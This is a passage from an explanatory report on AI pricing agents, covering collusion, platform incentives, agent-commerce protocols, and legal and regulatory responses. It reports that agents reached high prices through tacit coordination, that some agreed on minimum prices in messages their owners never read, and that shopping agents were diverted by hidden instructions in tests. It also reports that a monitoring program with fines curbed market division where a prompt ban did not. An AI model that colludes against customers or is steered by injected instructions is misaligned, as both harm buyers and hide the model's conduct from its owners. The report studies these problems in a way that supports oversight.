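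A platform that takes a percentage of sales may also have little reason to fight collusion. In the standard test market for pricing agents, with 1,000 potential customers and a 15% commission, the platform would collect:

| Price both sellers charge | Platform's commission |
|---|---|
| $1.473 (Nash equilibrium) | $208 |
| $1.73 | $222 |
| $1.925 (joint monopoly) | $211 |

The platform earns most when prices are more than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. It would therefore want to stop sellers from reaching the monopoly price, but not to make them compete fully. This calculation leaves out the customers that low prices might attract in later years, who could be worth far more than $14 to the platform.

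### Who writes the rules now?

Some of the rules for AI agents come from technical standards. *Virtual Agent Economies* names two of them. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools and data, and Google created Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different makers exchange messages. Both companies handed their standards to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, in 2025.

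Standards for shopping followed in September 2025, when Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol. A shopper digitally signs a statement of what an agent may buy, such as "a kettle for up to $40", and the shop and the bank can then check that the agent had permission. In the same month, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets an agent pay with a token that works only for a particular shop and amount. In January 2026, Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with companies including Shopify and Walmart.

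These protocols help with identity and permission. They can limit what a confused or hijacked agent spends, and they make it harder to deny having authorised a purchase. They don't determine which seller an agent sees first, how sellers set prices, or whether a shop has to deal with outside agents. The companies that wrote them also supply agents or sell goods, so they have an interest in details such as who handles the payment and who keeps the customer's data.

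Platforms decide the rest, and one company can have many roles. Amazon runs the store, ranks the products, sells advertising beside them and offers software to both buyers and sellers. In September 2026, it announced that its Seller Assistant could monitor a business continuously and adjust prices within limits set by the seller (Westmoreland, 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*). Sellers could also connect it to Anthropic's Claude in a trial version. Amazon's software for buyers is Alexa for Shopping, which more than 400 million customers used in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*). American customers who use it spend 50% more per order than those who don't, though people planning large orders may be more likely to use it.

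Outside agents have been less welcome. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI agent, citing concerns about security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). In October, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company expected to work with general-purpose agents but that its own assistant would be the main one customers use in its store.

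The security concern is real, since hidden instructions in messages have diverted shopping agents' payments in tests. But Amazon would have commercial reasons to keep outside agents out even if they were safe. An outside agent can compare Amazon's prices with other shops' and may ignore Amazon's adverts. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, write that a platform that admits outside agents gives up, among other things, the chance to steer customers. Jassy said outside agents were not why Amazon's advertising revenue grew more slowly than analysts had forecast.

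### Can a shop keep a customer's agent out?

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity tests how far the law supports a ban. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this, and that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic in a way that would let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

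An appeals court cancelled that order on August 4, 2026. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The court concluded that it is the user who enters Amazon's site, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon had argued that such an assistant does much more than an ordinary browser, but the court didn't decide how similar the two are.

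The court also wrote that the order banning the assistant "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the assistant.

The case is back in the district court, where Amazon has filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon says that Perplexity told the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The ruling relied on a description of those servers as never contacting Amazon's directly, so a different account of how the software works could matter a great deal.

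Even if the ruling stands, Amazon can still set rules for agents in its terms of service, as Rijo notes. It can also use technical barriers, as it did with Muse weeks after the appeals court's decision. But a barrier works only if Amazon can tell an agent from a person. An agent that works through its owner's browser, on the owner's computer and in the owner's account, looks much like the owner. If Amazon tightens its checks to catch such agents, it will also turn away some people shopping for themselves.

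## Who is responsible when independent agents cause harm together?

Suppose two shops charge $1.85 for a product that would cost $1.47 if they competed. Customers pay an extra 38 cents a unit whether the owners agreed on the price or their agents arrived at it separately. In the United States and the European Union, it is illegal for the owners to agree on the price, but charging a high price without an agreement generally isn't.

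US law forbids agreements that restrain trade. EU law also forbids "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal deal, and UK law is much the same. But a firm that charges a high price because it expects its rivals to do the same usually breaks no law. To outlaw this, a court would have to tell sellers to ignore their rivals' prices, or set the prices itself.

The legal position therefore depends on how the agents came to coordinate.

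| What happened | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on prices and use software to carry out the plan | Poster sellers set their software not to undercut each other | Illegal |
| Rivals use one vendor's pricing software | Landlords license the same rent-setting product | Depends on the data they share and what they understood |
| Separate algorithms learn to keep prices high | Q-learning agents in simulations | Generally legal |
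| Agents agree on prices in messages their owners never read | Anthropic's selling agents set minimum prices | Probably illegal in the EU, less settled in the US |

People who agree to fix prices are still responsible when software carries out the agreement. In 2015, David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the US to fixing prices with other sellers through their pricing software. A year later, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined another poster seller, Trod, £163,371 for a similar arrangement. GB eye, the other company involved, avoided a fine by reporting it.

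### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage is a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Each landlord signed its own contract with RealPage, so it wasn't obvious that the landlords had agreed to anything with one another. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the government's argument that they had. Landlords gave RealPage confidential data on signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy, which the software used to recommend rents to their competitors. The government alleged that this was an unlawful agreement to share information. It also alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align rents, and that they talked about a rising tide lifting all ships.

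The software also had "guardrails", rules that overrode its usual calculations in ways that tended to push rents up. For example, suppose the software may raise a $2,000 rent by up to 5% a day but lower it by only 2%. If demand justifies a 4% rise one day and a 4% cut the next, the rent rises to $2,080 and then falls only to $2,038.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different rules for running the software and training it. When the software recommends a rent, it may use public data and the landlord's own records but, with narrow exceptions, not other landlords' confidential data. RealPage may still train its models on other landlords' data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from current leases. The models may not estimate local effects for areas smaller than a state. Any limits on daily rises and falls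 in rent must be the same in both directions, and RealPage may not discourage landlords from rejecting a recommendation.

A judge approved the Justice Department's deal with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no damages under the deal and admitted no wrongdoing, Newsday reports. Renters had sued separately, and in October a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). In another 2026 ruling, a judge let five attorneys general seek fines and injunctions but not compensation for their residents, because the renters' settlements already covered those claims (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*). None of these settlements established whether the software broke the law.

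The federal settlement should make it harder for landlords to learn one another's private information. It would do less to stop the coordination that appears in simulations, where Q-learning agents kept prices high using only past prices and their own profits. Landlords and their software would still have access to the rents that competitors advertise.

Competitors don't break the law just by sharing a vendor. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had all licensed pricing software from Cendyn. The customers who sued didn't claim that the software passed confidential data between hotels, and by the time of the appeal they had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another. Two shops whose agents run on the same language model look more like these hotels than like RealPage's landlords, unless the model's provider uses one shop's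 private data to advise the other.

### New laws in California and New York

Two states have passed laws aimed at shared pricing software.

| | California, AB 325 | New York, section 340-b |
|---|---|---|
| Prices covered | Most goods and services | Residential rents and lease terms |
| Software covered | Used by two or more parties, with competitor data | Performs a "coordinating function" among landlords |
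| Must someone prove an agreement? | Yes, except in cases of coercion | No, knowing or reckless use counts as one |
| Separately built algorithms | Not covered | Probably not covered |

California's *AB 325* makes it illegal to use or distribute a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Algorithmic Accountability* quotes the definition, which covers any shared method that uses competitor data to "recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price". Read literally, this definition could include a language model that two shops use to respond to each other's prices. But the shops would break this part of the law only if they had also conspired, which was already illegal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), accordingly describes an earlier version of the bill as a clarification.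 The law also forbids coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's price, for example by threatening to cut off a shop that charges less.

AB 325 may matter more for its effect on lawsuits. According to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025), a conspiracy claim in federal court must generally include facts that rule out independent action. Customers can seldom provide such facts without seeing the sellers' software and messages, which they usually can't demand until the case is past the pleading stage. Under AB 325, California no longer requires those facts. Lawmakers dropped a proposed ban on algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data.

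New York's law goes further but covers only housing. It applies to landlords who follow such software's recommendations "knowingly or with reckless disregard" (Foley & Lardner, *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules*, 2025). The law treats this as an unlawful agreement, so nobody has to prove that the landlords made one. It also covers vendors that help landlords avoid competing by licensing them coordinating software (HSF Kramer, *New York's Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect*, 2025). The law took effect on December 15, 2025, and RealPage has sued over it (Bloomberg Government, *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law*, 2025).

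Neither law helps much when each shop has its own agent and the agents learn from public information to keep prices high. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes an explanation that AB 325 doesn't restrict firms' own pricing tools.

### When the agents make the deal themselves

In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee working under a firm's direction. A firm can't escape liability by saying that its algorithm chose the price. So if two shops' agents agree on minimum prices in a chat, both shops are probably liable in the EU, even if no human read the chat.

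In an earlier case, the operator of Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking system, sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies which knew of the message and didn't object had colluded. But proof that the message was sent wasn't enough on its own to show that an agency knew its contents. An owner whose own agent negotiated the price has a weaker claim to ignorance than a travel agency that didn't read the message.

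In the US, a company can be liable when employees fix prices in the course of their work, even if it ordered them not to. It is less clear whether courts will treat software the same way, because the agents making the agreement wouldn't be legal persons. Prosecutors would at least have good evidence, since agents that negotiate in writing leave transcripts unless the owner deletes them, whereas people who fix prices try not to leave a record. Requiring owners to keep these transcripts would cost little.

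In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can act against coordination that breaks no rule, because it can investigate a whole market and order changes without proving that any firm acted illegally. In a 2018 working paper, though, the CMA considered rivals' use of the same pricing software a more immediate risk than algorithms that learn to collude on their own.

### Could regulators ban algorithms that make threats?

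The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law forbid pricing algorithms that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. Investigators can test software for such a strategy by feeding it prices and seeing how it responds, but they can't examine a manager's thoughts this way.

The test would flag the Q-learning agents in the best-known experiment, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results suggest that the agents' price cuts may not be real punishments. A shop that cuts its price just to keep its customers would also appear to be punishing a rival.

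The test would miss other software, such as the GPT-4 agents that barely reacted to a rival's price cuts, or a seller that prices at random. A language model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, so investigators would have to test each owner's version and repeat the test whenever the provider updated the model. The ban seems better suited to simple rules written by people, such as a promise to match every price cut within a minute.

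### Auditing regret

Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang (2024) suggested that regulators examine a seller's data instead of its software. If a seller could have earned much more by charging less while its rivals' prices stayed the same, something other than ordinary competition may be keeping its price up.

The choice of regret measure matters a great deal. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to make. They always charge the same price as each other and split the customers equally. The price varies at random between 37 cents and $1, and the chance that it is at least *p* is 0.37/*p* for every *p* in that range. Customers pay 74 cents on average, and each seller earns 37 cents per round.

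If one seller had charged a fixed price *p* instead, it would have won every customer whenever the other charged more, and earned about *p* × 0.37/*p*, which is also 37 cents. Neither seller has any regret in the ordinary sense, so both would pass an audit for regret, although competition would have brought the price close to zero. The sellers wouldn't need to talk, because both could base their prices on the same public number, such as a market index.

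The two sellers would fail Hartline and colleagues' audit, which uses a stricter measure, equivalent to swap regret. For example, whenever both charged 80 cents, either one could have won all the customers instead of half by charging 79 cents.

High prices can pass even this audit if the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs. In the standard test market, where a unit costs $1, two sellers that both charge the monopoly price of $1.925 have a lot of regret, because either could earn more by charging less. But if a unit cost $1.53, $1.925 would be each seller's best price against the other. A regulator that couldn't rule out a cost of $1.53 would have to pass them. An owner who had overstated its costs to its agent would have records to support the false figure. Invoices would show what a seller paid for a kettle, but the cost of renting out a hotel room for one more night is much easier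 to dispute.

Sellers that haven't colluded can also fail the audit. It measures how well a seller maximises its profit, and a shopkeeper who changes prices once a year may do that badly. The GPT-5 nano agents that priced above the monopoly level also did it badly. The audit therefore makes more sense as a condition for using pricing software than as proof of wrongdoing. Sellers would also need data on what other prices would earn, which may mean experimenting on their customers.

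### A rule in the prompt, or a fine?

A simpler remedy would be to tell agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested this in *Institutional AI*, using the market from Lin and colleagues' study of agents that divided products between them. Two firms each choose how much of two products to sell. Each firm can make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. Each product's price is $100 minus half the total quantity sold.

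The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three set-ups paired a model with itself and three paired different models. With 15 runs of each, there were 90 runs under each of three conditions:

- The agents had no rule against collusion.
- The prompt contained a written ban on collusion and dividing the market.
- A monitoring program watched the firms' quantities. It issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (at least $200), and finally a suspension. Firms could work their way back to good standing, and each round they received a notice of their status.

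The researchers rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) using two measures. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms split it equally and 1 if one firm sells all of it. Specialisation measures how unevenly a firm divides its output between the products. The table shows both as percentages above their Nash equilibrium levels.

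| | No rule | Ban in the prompt | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs rated strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Concentration above Nash level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above Nash level (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The ban had no reliable effect. The average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Monitoring lowered the average rating in all six set-ups. An explicit ban worked better in the test of AI managers that TechRepublic described, perhaps because coercion is easier to recognise than market division, in which a firm that concentrates on the product it makes cheaply may seem to be doing nothing wrong.

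The fines were large compared with the gain from colluding. If the firms divide the market, with each selling only its cheaper product, each can earn $1,800 a round, compared with $1,444 in the Nash equilibrium. The lowest fine would take $630 of that, so dividing the market is less profitable than competing once the chance of a fine exceeds about 56% per round. Even so, the monitor penalised or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and issued nearly five fines per run on average.

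The monitor and the researchers' ratings relied on the same two measures, and neither measure includes the price. With Lin and colleagues' costs and demand, this can give strange results:

| Each firm sells (cheaper product, dearer product) | Price | Profit per firm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 and 27 (Nash equilibrium) | $63 | $1,444 | No evidence |
| 60 and 0 | $70 | $1,800 | Severe |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | Severe |
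| 35 and 25 | $70 | $1,550 | No evidence |

Agents in the original study often settled on quantities near 80 and 5. This is rated as severe collusion, yet customers pay less than they would in the Nash equilibrium. If the firms sell 35 and 25, they charge as much as if they had divided the market completely, but this is rated as no evidence of collusion. The monitor also looked for firms that moved together or chose very similar quantities, so it might catch some schemes of this kind.

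The experiment is good evidence that penalties change what agents do when a sentence in the prompt doesn't, but much weaker evidence that customers gained. The firms' total profit was 16% lower with monitoring than with no rule, but the fines account for some of that difference. The monitored agents also got regular feedback on their conduct. A condition with notices but no fines would have shown how much the feedback helped.

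In a real market, someone would have to run the monitor. A platform sees every seller's prices and can write fines into its contracts, but its commission may give it little reason to do either the monitoring or the fining. A regulator would need a law that let it fine sellers without their agreement.

### Which owner should pay?

When one agent harms one customer, making the owner pay works reasonably well. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) describe how Air Canada had to compensate a customer after its chatbot promised a price the airline didn't want to offer, and how a business owner honoured the wrong prices his software had quoted. They argue against simply applying the law on human agents to software, since software doesn't respond to penalties as an employee would. They would instead use that law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, and add a duty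 of loyalty to the goals that developers train agents to follow.

Deciding who should pay is harder when several agents raise prices together. In Lee's mixed markets, the seller that kept the price up earned less than the rivals that slightly undercut it. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, each Gemini seller earned about $85 more than in the Nash equilibrium, and each DeepSeek seller earned about $115 more. A rule that punished whoever raised the price would let the DeepSeek owners keep the larger gain. Taking away each seller's extra profit would cost the DeepSeek owners more than the Gemini owners, even though the DeepSeek sellers had charged customers less.

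US law avoids this problem for ordinary cartels by making every member liable for the whole loss, but this rule applies only when there is an agreement. Without one, an owner may not know that its agent is helping to keep prices high. If owners were liable for high prices alone, their penalties would depend largely on which model their competitors had bought, as profits did in Lee's experiments.

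The provider may also be partly to blame. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for providers, advertisers and others whose interests an agent may serve without its user knowing. Fining the owner does little good if the provider's training caused the harm and the owner can't see or change that training. But one sentence in an owner's instructions can also raise prices considerably, and the provider may never see it.

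It seems fairest to hold owners responsible for what they can control, namely their instructions and any written deals their agents make. Providers could be required to test how their models behave against copies of themselves and against other models, and to tell owners what they find. These duties would not make every high price illegal, but they are easier to enforce than a rule about what an algorithm intended.

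### Registering agents

All of this assumes somebody can find the owner. Hadfield and Koh ask what legal infrastructure would give AI agents an incentive to behave well. One possibility is a register that links each agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. A cheated customer would know whom to sue, and an agent couldn't escape a bad record by changing its name. But a register wouldn't make tacit collusion illegal, and most sellers on large platforms already have accounts that can be traced to them. It would help most in open markets where anyone can send an agent.

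A bolder idea is to give agents a legal identity, like a company's, so that they could hold money and others could sue them. This could make things worse if owners used agents to avoid liability. Suppose an agent holds $10,000 and earns its owner $50,000 through fraud. Even if a court takes everything the agent has, the owner is still $40,000 ahead. To prevent this, the law would have to let victims sue the owner as well, or require each agent to carry enough insurance to cover the harm it could do.
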